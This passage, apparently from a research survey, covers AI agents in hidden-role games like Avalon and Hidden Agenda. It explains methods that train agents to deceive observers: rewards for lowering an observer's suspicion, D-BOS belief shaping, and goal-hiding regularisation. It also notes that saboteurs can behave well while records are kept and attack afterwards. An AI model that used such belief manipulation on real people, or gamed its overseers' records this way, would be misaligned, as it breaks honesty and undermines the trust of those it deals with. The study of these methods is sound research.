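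*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method uses records of past interactions to choose from a set of candidate policies. It selects the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy certain limits, for example on collisions, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. If no policy qualifies, it returns "no solution". The method also estimates each teammate's type, but only to make its calculations more precise, so a wrong estimate does not invalidate the statistical guarantee on the limits. The guarantee requires teammates to keep behaving as they did in the records, whatever the agent does. A saboteur could therefore defeat it by behaving well only while the records were being made.

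## Simulation: agents that hide or reveal their side

In a hidden-role game, an action changes both the state of the game and what observers believe about the actor. A saboteur can control those beliefs by behaving well while others are keeping records and attacking afterwards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that concealment has no counterpart in single-agent problems. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building also has to discover hidden facts, but nothing in the building is trying to mislead it.

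In some simulations, agents learned to manage observers' beliefs just by trying to win. In others, researchers rewarded them for misleading observers or gave them a way to calculate how an action would change an observer's belief.

### Partnering and voting without language

Kopparapu and colleagues based their game Hidden Agenda partly on the video game *Among Us*. Four Crewmates and one Impostor move around a map, each seeing only a nearby area of 11 × 11 squares. The Crewmates win by carrying 32 fuel cells, at most two at a time, from the corner rooms to a central deposit. The Impostor knows everyone's role and can freeze a Crewmate for the rest of the game with a short-range beam. It wins when only one Crewmate is still active.

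A vote begins when a Crewmate witnesses a freezing attempt, or after 200 steps without a vote. For 25 steps, each player can vote for someone or abstain, see how the others have just voted, and change their vote. Anyone with at least half of the final votes is out of the game, and the Crewmates win if that player is the Impostor. The players can't talk, so their votes are their only explicit messages.

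Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents together for a billion steps. During training, the part of each agent that estimates future rewards received every player's role and distance, and the agent's memory network was trained to predict the roles. The agents had no access to the true roles when choosing their actions.

Kopparapu and colleagues repeated the training ten times. In five runs, the Impostor came to win mainly by freezing Crewmates. The Crewmates came to win mainly by voting out the Impostor in three runs and by collecting fuel in the other two. The researchers explain that once one side was winning quickly, the other had too little useful experience to learn a counter-strategy. The convention that lasts may therefore depend on which side happened to improve first.

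The Crewmates' memory networks learned to predict roles sooner in the runs that the Crewmates came to dominate. By the end of training, however, the predictions were about equally good whichever side was winning, so how well the networks could finally identify the Impostor does not explain the different outcomes. Without the extra help in training, all ten runs ended with the Impostor winning mainly by freezing Crewmates. That comparison removed both kinds of help at once, so it does not show which one the Crewmates needed.

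Some Impostors learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates, which leaves no witnesses. In the runs that Crewmates won by collecting fuel, they worked in pairs. If the Impostor froze one partner, the other could see who did it and vote against that agent. Over ten recorded games, partners also tended to cast the same final vote, though this could be because they had seen the same events rather than because they trusted each other's votes.

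One recorded game shows how votes can carry information. The Impostor tried to freeze the pink Crewmate and missed. The others could not tell which of the two had fired, and they mistakenly voted out pink. The Impostor then attacked the green Crewmate and missed again. In the next vote, green voted for the Impostor at almost every step, and the purple Crewmate eventually did the same, which won the game for the Crewmates. This is Kopparapu and colleagues' interpretation of the votes, and the agents may have voted as they did for other reasons.

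Each agent also trained with the same four companions, always in the same roles. The players' colours changed from game to game, but the Crewmates could still learn to recognise one Impostor's habits.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding

Researchers can also build concealment into an agent's reward. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did this with a single adjustable number. In their first game, one agent, Alice, knows which of two corners of a grid contains a prize. A second agent, Bob, has to infer this by watching her. Alice trains alone to maximise

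E[reward] + β × *I*(action; goal | state)

The term *I* is the mutual information between Alice's action and her goal, which measures how much an observer who knows her position could learn about the goal from her next action. If β is positive, Alice heads towards the correct side at once. If β is negative, she walks straight up the grid for as long as she can without lengthening her route. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the prize when Alice hid her goal than when she signalled it.

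Hiding can also require a longer route. In another of their games, Alice could take a short route to a key that opened only the correct door, or a longer one to a master key that opened both. When she had no reason to hide, she never took the master key, and Bob reached the door no later than she did in almost every game. With a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and in those runs Bob reached the door no later than she did in much less than half of the games.

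This method needs no model of Bob, but the researchers have to decide in advance whether Alice should help or mislead him. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, instead based the reward on an estimate of what an observer believes. They called the method Bayesian belief manipulation and tested it in their own game, Rescue-the-General. One red player tries to find and kill a general before four blue players can rescue the general, and one green player is neutral.

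Let *z*\* be the agent's true role and P(*z*) the probability that the observer currently gives to role *z*. After the agent takes action *a*, it calculates

ρ = π<sub>*z*\*</sub>(*a* | *h*) / Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*z*) × π<sub>*z*</sub>(*a* | *h*)

and receives an extra reward of −log ρ. Here *h* is the agent's estimate of what the observer thinks the agent has seen. By Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by ρ, so the extra reward is positive when that belief falls.

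Suppose a Spy in The Resistance is on a two-person mission with an observer who thinks the Spy is equally likely to be on either side. The observer expects Spies to sabotage 80% of the time. If the Spy plays Success, the observer's suspicion falls from 0.5 to 0.167, so ρ is one third and the extra reward is 1.10. If the Spy plays Fail, suspicion rises to 1, so ρ is 2 and the extra reward is −0.69. (This and the later worked examples are original calculations.)

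If the agent values early and late rewards equally, these rewards add up over a whole game to the logarithm of the ratio of the observer's initial belief to its final belief. The total depends only on how badly the observer misjudges the agent at the end, regardless of what the agent gained or lost from that misjudgment.

### When watching is worse than counting

Blue players scored 0.617 ± 0.08 at predicting roles when they faced opponents trained with the deception reward, and 0.707 ± 0.07 when they faced other opponents. Aitchison and colleagues give 0.659 as the score for someone who knows only how many players hold each role. Blue players facing deceptive opponents therefore did worse on average than if they had ignored everyone's behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak because 0.659 lies well within the margin of error around 0.617.

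An observer who is wrong about how opponents behave can do worse than if she relied on base rates alone. Suppose three of the five other players are her teammates, as they are for a blue player in Rescue-the-General. If she calls everyone a teammate, she is right 60% of the time. Suppose instead that she expects 80% of teammates and 20% of opponents to help with some task, but opponents have learned to help as often as teammates do. She will call the helpers teammates and the others opponents. She will be correct for 60% of the helpers but only 40% of the others, or 56% of players overall.

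Her opponents can push her accuracy below 60% only by exploiting a mistake in her likelihoods. Perfect imitation is not enough by itself, because if she knew that opponents helped as often as teammates, she would disregard the help and be right 60% of the time again. Agents that train together could create mistakes in observers' likelihoods by changing their behaviour faster than the observers can learn about the change.

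Misleading the blue players helped red only a little, raising its average score from −8.71 to −7.21. Blue players learned to behave in ways that revealed their side, while the green player learned to conceal its own.

### Learning which beliefs are useful

In May 2026, Sane and colleagues published an alternative called D-BOS (differentiable belief-based opponent shaping). The agent learns which beliefs in other players lead to more reward from the game itself, then adjusts its behaviour to produce those beliefs. It receives no separate reward for hiding or revealing anything.

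The agent keeps an estimate of each observer's belief about its role. Let **b**<sub>*t*</sub> be the list of probabilities that an observer gives to the possible roles at step *t*, and **ℓ**<sub>*t*</sub> the list of log-likelihoods of the agent's latest action, one for each role. The new belief is

**b**<sub>*t*+1</sub> = softmax(**ℓ**<sub>*t*</sub> + log **b**<sub>*t*</sub>)

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each entry in a list and divides each result by their total. Applied to log-likelihoods plus log-priors, it gives Bayes' rule, because *e* to the power of each sum is the likelihood times the prior. Writing the rule this way lets a program use calculus to find how a small change in the agent's policy would change the observer's belief.

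With two roles, a small change in the log-likelihood of one of them changes the observer's belief *b* in that role by *b*(1 − *b*) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when the observer is undecided and about 0.01 when she is 99% sure. The agent therefore has most influence early on, before observers have made up their minds.

Training then repeats these steps:

- The agent plays some games and records its actions.
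- For each stretch of *k* actions, it applies the softmax update *k* times to estimate what every observer believes at the end.
- A separate network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from that point, given what it sees and what the observers believe. This is the learned value of a belief state.
- The program works backwards through the *k* updates to find how to change the policy so that the final beliefs have a higher value. It adds this correction to an ordinary reinforcement learning method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

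The correction will make the agent's role clearer if the agent earns more when others recognise it, and less clear if it earns more when they are mistaken. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) describes a similar result in a simpler contest, where an attacker plans a route and a defender places barriers. The attacker learned to conceal how it represented the terrain because this improved its results.

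### Errors that grow with foresight

D-BOS can look further ahead with a larger *k*, but any mistake about what observers see can then build up. Let ε be the largest error in any of the agent's log-likelihoods at a single step. Sane and colleagues prove that after *k* steps, the estimated belief **b̂** and the observer's true belief **b** satisfy

‖**b̂** − **b**‖<sub>1</sub> ≤ 2*k*ε

The left-hand side is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of all the roles. With two roles and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the agent to be wrong about the observer's belief by 0.1 after one step, 0.3 after three and 0.5 after five. The true worst case after five steps is about half that, 0.245, which is still enough for the agent to mistake an undecided observer for a fairly suspicious one.

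The possible error in the policy correction grows faster, because part of its bound is proportional to *k*². The bound also contains a factor of 1/*b*<sub>min</sub>², where *b*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest probability that the observer gives to any role. This factor is 100 when *b*<sub>min</sub> is 0.1 and 10,000 when it is 0.01, so the calculation is least reliable when an observer is nearly certain.

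One source of error is the agent's model of its observers. The simpler version of D-BOS uses the agent's own observation in place of each observer's view. This is a poor substitute in Avalon, where a Spy's observation includes private information that no Resistance member has. The other version uses an extra network to predict each observer's view separately.

### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO and with Bayesian belief manipulation. Their version of Avalon has two Spies and three Resistance members but no Merlin or Assassin, so it is effectively The Resistance. The agent that shapes beliefs is one of the Spies. In the coin game, this agent is secretly either selfish or altruistic and collects coins on a small grid alongside three observers. The table gives means and standard errors, which show how much each mean might vary by chance.

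| Method | Avalon: win rate | Rescue-the-General: red's win rate | Coin game: agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping (PPO) | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
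| D-BOS, *k* = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 1, separate model of each observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
| D-BOS, *k* = 3, separate model of each observer | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

The strongest result is for Avalon with a separate model of each observer. With *k* = 1, the three training runs produced win rates of 0.49, 0.53 and 0.65, all higher than the best of the three runs without shaping (0.29, 0.34 and 0.40). It is less certain how much of the improvement came from modelling the observers separately, because the simpler version with *k* = 1 varied so much between runs.

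In Rescue-the-General, D-BOS had its highest average win rate with *k* = 3, but the standard error was two thirds as large as the win rate. The win rate fell sharply at *k* = 5, as Sane and colleagues expected from their bound. However, a bound only limits how large the error can be, and the other games do not follow the same pattern. In Avalon, the simpler version did about as well with *k* = 5 as with *k* = 3, and in the coin game *k* = 5 had the best average.

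That average in the coin game is also too uncertain to establish an improvement. Sane and colleagues suggest that D-BOS can do little there because the agent's role keeps changing and its movements give observers little information.

### Misleading an observer and winning the game

Bayesian belief manipulation seemed to confuse observers in Aitchison and colleagues' study, but it had the lowest average when Sane and colleagues tested it in Avalon and Rescue-the-General. These findings are compatible because an agent can mislead observers without benefiting. For example, a Spy who never plays Fail looks loyal but lets the Resistance complete its three missions.

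Good Spies look loyal only when it helps them. As described earlier, the best Spies in five-player Resistance win at least 70% of games by sabotaging only three-person missions. If Sane and colleagues used the standard mission sizes, even their best Spies fell well short of this, winning 55.7% of games.

The deception reward can discourage necessary sabotage. Sane and colleagues' Avalon gives 1 point to the side that wins a mission and −1 to the other, and multiplies the deception reward by 0.5. In the two-person mission described earlier, the Spy would earn 0.90 more in deception reward by playing Success than by playing Fail, which is almost half of the 2 points it would lose by letting the mission succeed. The Spy would earn the same 0.90 on the last mission, when the observer's belief no longer matters, although the much larger reward for winning would outweigh it.

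Because the reward depends on the logarithm of suspicion, an agent earns as much by reducing an observer's suspicion from 0.02 to 0.01 as from 0.6 to 0.3. But only the larger reduction is likely to move the observer across her trust threshold and change what she does.

Sane and colleagues offer a different explanation. They call the deception reward myopic because the agent calculates it one step at a time, and argue that it makes agents so artificially cautious that observers easily detect them. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises the sum of its future rewards, so it can accept suspicion now to cause more confusion later. Easy detection would also contradict the earlier finding that observers predicted roles less well. Sane and colleagues' tables give win rates and returns but no measure of role prediction, so they do not show whether observers detect these agents easily.

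The two studies disagree about whether the deception reward helps red in Rescue-the-General. Red's average score rose in the earlier study, while its win rate fell from 0.101 to 0.047 in the later one. That fall is only slightly larger than its standard error. Red's win rate also dropped late in training under every method, as the blue players began to win, so the comparison depends partly on when the researchers measured it. In Avalon, the three runs with the reward had win rates of 0.44, 0.15 and 0.14. The first was higher than in any run without shaping, so three runs are too few to show that the reward generally does harm.

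### Opponents that trained together

Sane and colleagues measured win rates against fixed copies of the opponents that had trained alongside the agent. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. This limitation matters particularly for deception, because an action misleads observers only if they interpret it as the deceiver expects. A Spy may learn that its usual opponents trust anyone who approves the first team, then meet a group that finds such approval suspicious.

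In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that agents trained together can appear to improve when they are only adapting more closely to one another. Their tests therefore put trained agents among players they have never met. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random did better than all the trained agents. It stayed out of the way of the competent strangers it worked with, while the trained agents interfered.

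The collection includes three tests for Hidden Agenda:

- A group of trained Crewmates faces an unfamiliar Impostor that attacks at the first opportunity.
- A trained Impostor joins unfamiliar Crewmates who are not very good at detecting it.
- Two trained Crewmates work with two unfamiliar ones against an unfamiliar Impostor that hunts them.

These tests would reveal whether a Crewmate can recognise only one particular Impostor, but none of them tests trained Crewmates against an unfamiliar Impostor that is skilled at deception.

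### Revealing a side to some observers and not others

Members of the uninformed side usually want their teammates to recognise them, but they may also need to hide what they know from their opponents. A seer in Werewolf who announces a discovery helps the villagers but also gives the werewolves an obvious target for the next night. Merlin has the same problem in Avalon, where guiding his teammates can reveal him to the Assassin.

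Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, studied when an agent can inform one observer and mislead another with the same actions. In their example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck collects two of the four. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but a hostile one cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck collects both packages from A, the friendly observer knows which two it has, while the hostile one cannot rule out any of the six possible pairs. If the truck collects one from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs.

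This works only because the two observers receive different information and the agent knows what each can see. If both had the same information, anything the truck did to inform one would also inform the other. Kulkarni and colleagues note that even when the observers' information differs, an agent may have to be less clear to its friends in order to confuse its enemies.

A loyal player in a hidden-role game has a harder problem, because most votes and statements are public and she may not know which observers are her friends. If she signals her loyalty publicly, her opponents can imitate the signal. The detective in Braverman and colleagues' version of Mafia avoided this by writing privately, and only to players already known to be citizens.

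Modelling each observer separately, as D-BOS does, should help an agent that has to give different impressions to different people. Sane and colleagues' Avalon results do not test this properly because the agent was a Spy. In the ordinary version of the game, the agent's only teammate already knew its side, so the agent had little reason to reveal itself to anyone.

In Avalon, the opponents can also learn more from Merlin's votes than the teammates can. Suppose Merlin rejects every team that contains a Spy, while an ordinary Resistance member rejects such teams half the time. The Spies know each other, so when a player rejects three of these teams in a row, they can see that every vote was correct. Their belief that this player is Merlin rises from one third to 0.8. Ordinary Resistance members can't check the votes this way because they don't know which teams contained Spies.

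Merlin can reduce the danger by voting less accurately. If Merlin rejects teams with Spies only three quarters of the time, three rejections in a row raise the Spies' belief that this player is Merlin to 0.63. If Merlin votes exactly like everyone else, that belief stays at one third, but then Merlin's votes do not help the Resistance.

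## Live play: a planning agent among human Avalon players

Most of the trained agents described so far played only with other programs, often ones that had trained alongside them. In 2019, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner, Parkes and Tenenbaum tested a program called DeepRole in games with people it had never played with before. They had trained it entirely through self-play on five-player Avalon with the Merlin and Assassin roles.

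DeepRole extends DeepStack, a 2017 program for two-player no-limit poker that combined a planning algorithm with neural networks. In poker, only the cards are hidden, because all bets are public. Avalon players also act in secret when they play their mission cards, so DeepRole had to reason about hidden moves as well.

### Planning by regret

DeepRole plans with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which improves a strategy by playing it against itself many times:

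- In the first round, every player chooses each available action equally often.
- At each decision, the algorithm calculates how well each action would do if the other players kept to their current strategies.
- It subtracts the result of the player's current mixture of actions and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. In DeepRole's version, a total that falls below zero goes back to zero.
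- In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret.
- At the end, the algorithm averages the strategies from the rounds, leaving out the earliest ones.

Suppose a Spy on a mission starts by playing Success and Fail equally often, and would win 50% of games after Success and 60% after Fail. (This and the later worked examples are original calculations.) The mixture wins 55%, so the regret for Fail rises to 0.05 and the regret for Success stays at zero. In the second round, the Spy always plays Fail. If the others' strategies have changed so that Success would win 62% of games and Fail 54%, the regret for Success rises to 0.08 and the regret for Fail stays at 0.05. In the third round, the Spy plays Success with probability 0.08/0.13, or 62%.

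The algorithm is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision by the probability that the deal and the other players' choices would lead there if the player were trying to get there. It can therefore improve a player's choices even in positions the player currently avoids.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies produced by counterfactual regret minimization approach a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a bound on the remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, Abou Risk and Szafron note that the guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen. Avalon has two sides with opposite interests, but its five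 players know different things and choose separately, so the guarantee does not apply. MIT News therefore wrongly describes the result, in *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games*, as a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent.

CFR has a mixed record in three-player poker. According to *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020), it came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a very small game, but not in the larger Leduc hold 'em. For larger groups, *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proves the weaker guarantee that CFR eliminates strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The paper also describes a CFR program that won the three-player events of a 2012 computer poker competition. Serrino and colleagues had to find out by experiment whether the method would work in a hidden-role game.

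### A belief over 60 assignments

Each of the ten possible pairs of Spies allows six assignments of roles, since either Spy may be the Assassin and any of the other three players may be Merlin. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 assignments, based only on public events. Each player can narrow these down using private information. For example, an ordinary Resistance member can rule out all but the 24 assignments in which she has that role.

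After a public history *h*, DeepRole's belief in an assignment ρ is

*b*(ρ | *h*) ∝ *b*(ρ) × *C*(ρ, *h*) × π<sub>1</sub>(*h* | ρ) × … × π<sub>5</sub>(*h* | ρ)

where π<sub>*i*</sub>(*h* | ρ) is the probability that player *i* would have made the moves in *h*, given what *i* would know under ρ. *C*(ρ, *h*) is 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. Without *C*, this is Bayes' rule with the players' strategies as likelihoods. These strategies come from DeepRole's own planning, so it judges other players by what it would have done in their place. A loyal player who votes in an unusual way may therefore look like a Spy.

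The formula needs *C* because it calculates each player's likelihood separately. Suppose A and B go on a two-person mission and one Fail card comes up. If both were in the Resistance, each would have played Success with probability 1. The product of these probabilities is also 1, even though two Resistance players could not have produced a Fail card.

The table shows the effect on an outside observer's belief if each Spy sabotages with probability 0.8.

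| Spies | Before the mission | Multiplying separate likelihoods | After removing impossible assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of A and B, one of C, D and E | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.938 |
| A and B | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Two of C, D and E | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0 |

Without the correction, the probability of the impossible cases rises, because a Resistance member always passes while a Spy sabotages only some of the time. Serrino and colleagues note that poker programs do not need this step because poker players see every action.

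DeepRole also uses deduction to work out hidden moves. If a mission fails and an assignment puts only one Spy on the team, that Spy must have played the Fail card. Serrino and colleagues' method relies on such deductions. When both Spies are on the team and only one Fail card appears, it cannot determine which Spy played it, so the table counts both possibilities, as in the earlier mission example.

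Because the belief is public, DeepRole can also estimate how its own actions look to others. Serrino told MIT News that after a two-player mission fails, the bot probably won't propose the same team again, since it infers the other players distrust it.

### Looking ahead with value networks

A full Avalon game is much too large for CFR. The longest game has 25 proposals, each with ten possible teams and 16 relevant vote patterns, which gives more than 10<sup>55</sup> possible sequences. Poker programs can simplify the game by treating a bet of 104 chips like one of 105, but in Avalon no other move is similar enough to approving a team to be treated the same way.

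DeepRole instead looks ahead only as far as the next proposal and uses neural networks to estimate each player's prospects from there. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of successful missions so far (0 to 2), failed missions (0 to 2) and proposal number (1 to 5). Each network takes in the proposer's identity and the 60 probabilities in the public belief.

The last part of each network, the win layer, estimates the probability that the Resistance will win under each assignment. The Spies' chance is 1 minus that probability. DeepRole then calculates each player's chance of winning by weighting these estimates by how likely it believes each assignment is. For example, if only two assignments were possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the Resistance would win 50% of games under the first and 20% under the second, a Resistance member's chance of winning would be 41%.

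DeepStack's networks estimated values for the players without this structure. Serrino and colleagues calculate that the win layer reduces the number of values to estimate from 300 to 60. It also ensures that the estimates for teammates agree under each assignment.

Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game, so that the networks for later proposals could supply the values needed to train the earlier ones. For each network, they generated 120,000 situations with random beliefs and solved them with 1,500 rounds of CFR. The process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no records of human play. One reviewer of their paper warned that needing so many separate networks would make the method hard to scale.

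DeepRole compares votes and teams by how they affect its chance of winning, so the confidence it needs in a player depends on the score, the number of proposals left and the alternatives. It has no explicit trust threshold like the one in IDRL, the Red-10 program.

### Contests with other programs

Serrino and colleagues first compared DeepRole with five other programs. One chose its moves at random, and two used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game. Another used CFR on a simplified version of Avalon that grouped situations by a few facts, such as how many failed missions each player had joined. The last, LogicBot, listed the role assignments that fitted its observations, picked one at random, and acted as if it were true.

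The researchers filled four seats with different mixtures of DeepRole and a rival, then compared how often each program won in the fifth seat. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each mixture. DeepRole won more often than the rival in most mixtures, including all those with at least two other DeepRole players.

They then asked which program players would end up using if they gradually switched to whichever was winning more. Among DeepRole, LogicBot and the simpler CFR program, a population using only DeepRole was stable, and more starting mixtures led to it than to any other stable outcome. LogicBot makes deductions but ignores how likely each role is to behave in a certain way, so its weaker results suggest that this evidence is useful. However, LogicBot also played crudely as a Spy, proposing teams at random, which may have contributed to those results.

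A version of DeepRole without the win layer needed more training data, made larger errors on new situations and played worse than the complete program. A version that also lacked the deduction step was weaker still. Serrino and colleagues did not test removing only the deduction step, so they could not show how much it adds to the complete program.

More planning also helped. Versions using 10, 30 and 100 rounds of CFR per move played one another. None could take over a population made up entirely of another version, but more starting mixtures shifted towards the versions that planned longer.

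DeepRole's advantage was most consistent when it played with copies of itself. Because the copies vote as it expects, these contests could not show how well it would infer the roles of unfamiliar players.

### The trial on ProAvalon

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole with people on ProAvalon, a website where enthusiasts play Avalon. They collected 2,189 games that mixed people and bots. One DeepRole played with four people in 80 of these games, and one person played with four DeepRoles in 1,451. The remaining 658 presumably had two or three bots.

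The table compares how often the player in the fifth seat won, with standard errors.

| Fifth player | Overall | As Resistance | As Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with four humans | 48.1% ± 1.2 | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 59.7% ± 1.9 |
| DeepRole, with four humans | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 51.4% ± 8.2 | 67.4% ± 7.1 |
| Human, with four DeepRoles | 38.8% ± 1.3 | 25.6% ± 1.5 | 57.8% ± 2.0 |
| DeepRole, with four DeepRoles | 46.9% ± 0.6 | 34.4% ± 0.7 | 65.6% ± 0.9 |

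DeepRole had a higher average win rate than a human in every comparison. Playing with four humans, it won 48 of its 80 games, 11.9 percentage points above the human average, or about 2.1 standard errors. This is reasonable evidence of an advantage, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

The evidence for each side separately is weaker. DeepRole was 11.1 points ahead as a Resistance member (about 1.3 standard errors) and 7.7 points ahead as a Spy (about 1.0), and either difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence of an overall advantage than of DeepRole being both a better teammate for the Resistance and a better Spy.

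DeepRole was also lucky with its roles. It was a Spy in 43 of the 80 games, compared with the 32 expected from the rules, and Spies win more often. If its Spy games are weighted at the expected 40%, its overall win rate falls from 60.0% to 57.8%, which leaves an advantage over humans of 9.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors.

The published standard errors for the groups with only humans or only bots are also slightly off. Serrino and colleagues counted each seat as a separate result, even though teammates win or lose together. The 1,675 human results come from 335 games, and the 7,500 DeepRole results come from 1,500. Counting games instead raises the standard error of the human Resistance win rate from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. This hardly changes the comparisons above, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 games.

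The comparison among four DeepRoles uses far more games, and the bot's 8.1-point advantage there is more than five standard errors. However, it is weaker evidence about recognising unfamiliar teammates. A person who replaces the fifth DeepRole does not vote as the other four expect, so a competent player could lose more often just because they vote differently.

The groups of people may also have differed in skill. Serrino and colleagues describe the players as avid but had no way to measure their absolute skill. Blum (2019), in *Friend or foe?*, calls DeepRole's play "superhuman", but the trial compared DeepRole with the average player on one website, not with the best players.

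Two games that players described on video show how DeepRole dealt with Merlin. In one, a human Resistance member worked out who the Spies were and could not understand why a teammate kept rejecting teams without Spies. Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as an attempt by the teammate, who was Merlin, to look ignorant. In the other, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without Spies. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, as the Assassin, identified the player as Merlin and won.

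### Whether good beliefs won the games

Serrino and colleagues also recorded the probability that DeepRole gave to the true pair of Spies when it played in the Resistance with four humans. In games where three missions succeeded, this probability rose quickly towards 1. These can include games that the Spies then won by finding Merlin. In games where three missions failed, DeepRole often did not identify the Spies. These patterns come from a small sample of 37 games.

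An accurate belief should help the Resistance win, since a player who knows who the Spies are can reject teams that include them. Serrino and colleagues suggest that failing to identify the Spies was often the reason for a loss. But losing could also have caused the failure to identify them, or a third factor could explain both. For instance, careless Spies are easier to identify and more likely to lose.

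A second analysis supports this last explanation. Serrino and colleagues gave DeepRole the records of games between humans, seen from the position of one Resistance member. The probability it assigned to the true Spies again rose faster in games with three successful missions. DeepRole did not play in these games, so its beliefs could not have affected who won. The researchers suggest that games with successful missions gave all the players better information.

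DeepRole also uses mission results as evidence. Suppose a Resistance member goes on a three-person mission knowing only her own role, and each Spy on the team sabotages with probability 0.8. She initially assigns a probability of 0.167 to the true pair of Spies. This rises to 0.54 if neither Spy is on the team and the mission succeeds, but only to 0.23 if one Spy is on the team and plays the only Fail card. An equally skilled observer would therefore tend to learn faster in games that the Resistance was winning.

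The games between programs give clearer evidence that beliefs affect results, because the program did worse when researchers removed its deduction step. Researchers could run a similar test with people by weakening DeepRole's inference in randomly chosen games and comparing its win rates with and without the change.

### A silent player that everyone knew was a bot

The human players could chat freely, but DeepRole neither wrote messages nor read them. It still did well using only proposals, votes and mission results. This shows that players' actions alone can give an agent enough information to compete with ordinary players who talk, though DeepRole might have done better if it had understood the chat.

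Silence may also have helped DeepRole when it was a Spy. A human Spy has to explain suspicious votes and may contradict something they said earlier. A human who refused to speak would probably attract suspicion, but the other players knew which players were bots and expected them to be silent, so they could not infer DeepRole's side from its silence.

Knowing who the bots were could also have changed how people played. They might have trusted a bot's votes more than a stranger's, paid less attention to the bot, or learned its habits over several games. The trial cannot separate these effects from the quality of DeepRole's decisions. Hiding which players were bots would remove these effects, but the bots would then need to talk convincingly.

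### What self-play could not have shown

When all five players use the same program, its overall win rate hardly measures its skill. Three players win if the Resistance wins and two if the Spies win, so even a program that plays at random must average between 40% and 60%. DeepRole's 46.9% means only that the Resistance won 34.4% of the games. The two-thirds value that Carminati and colleagues calculated for the Resistance is not a fair comparison, because it assumes private messages.

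Self-play can also hide a program's dependence on its own conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players give each other limited hints, a leading self-play program scored 23.99 with copies of itself. According to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), it scored 20.99 with programs trained the same way from different random starting points, but only 9.15 with people. A program trained to avoid arbitrary conventions scored 15.75 with people.

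Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem in a game based on the video game Overcooked. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

In the ProAvalon trial, a hidden-role program trained through self-play did not suffer such a collapse when it played with people. Serrino and colleagues argue that planning during the game can help DeepRole in situations unlike those in its training. The rules may also help, because a Fail card eliminates the same role assignments whoever is playing, whereas a hint in Hanabi is useful only if both players interpret it the same way. The trial did not test either explanation directly.

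Later researchers have tried to prepare agents for strangers by varying the partners they train with. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and used them as partners for a new agent. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) used 16 partners with different styles and levels of skill, then tested the agent with 16 others. These methods prepare agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but don't address the possibility that a partner is secretly an opponent.

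*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of GRAIL, an Avalon agent that could talk, with human players who did not know that any bots were present. GRAIL combines a language model with a separate system for calculating beliefs about roles. Unlike DeepRole, it learned how each role tends to behave from more than 100,000 recorded games. The trial used six players and no Merlin. Three GRAIL agents and one person played against two human Spies and won 10 of 15 games. When agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GRAIL, their team won 4 of 15.

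GRAIL's votes also distinguished teams with Spies from teams without them better than the human players' votes did. But Rahimirad and colleagues did not measure how often all-human teams would have won, so the win rates do not show whether GRAIL was a better teammate than a person, which is the kind of comparison the ProAvalon trial tried to make. By the end of these games, GRAIL's beliefs separated Spies from loyal players, but never as confidently as when language models played the Spies. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that the human Spies were better at deception than the language models.

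## Language models: reading other players and acting on the result

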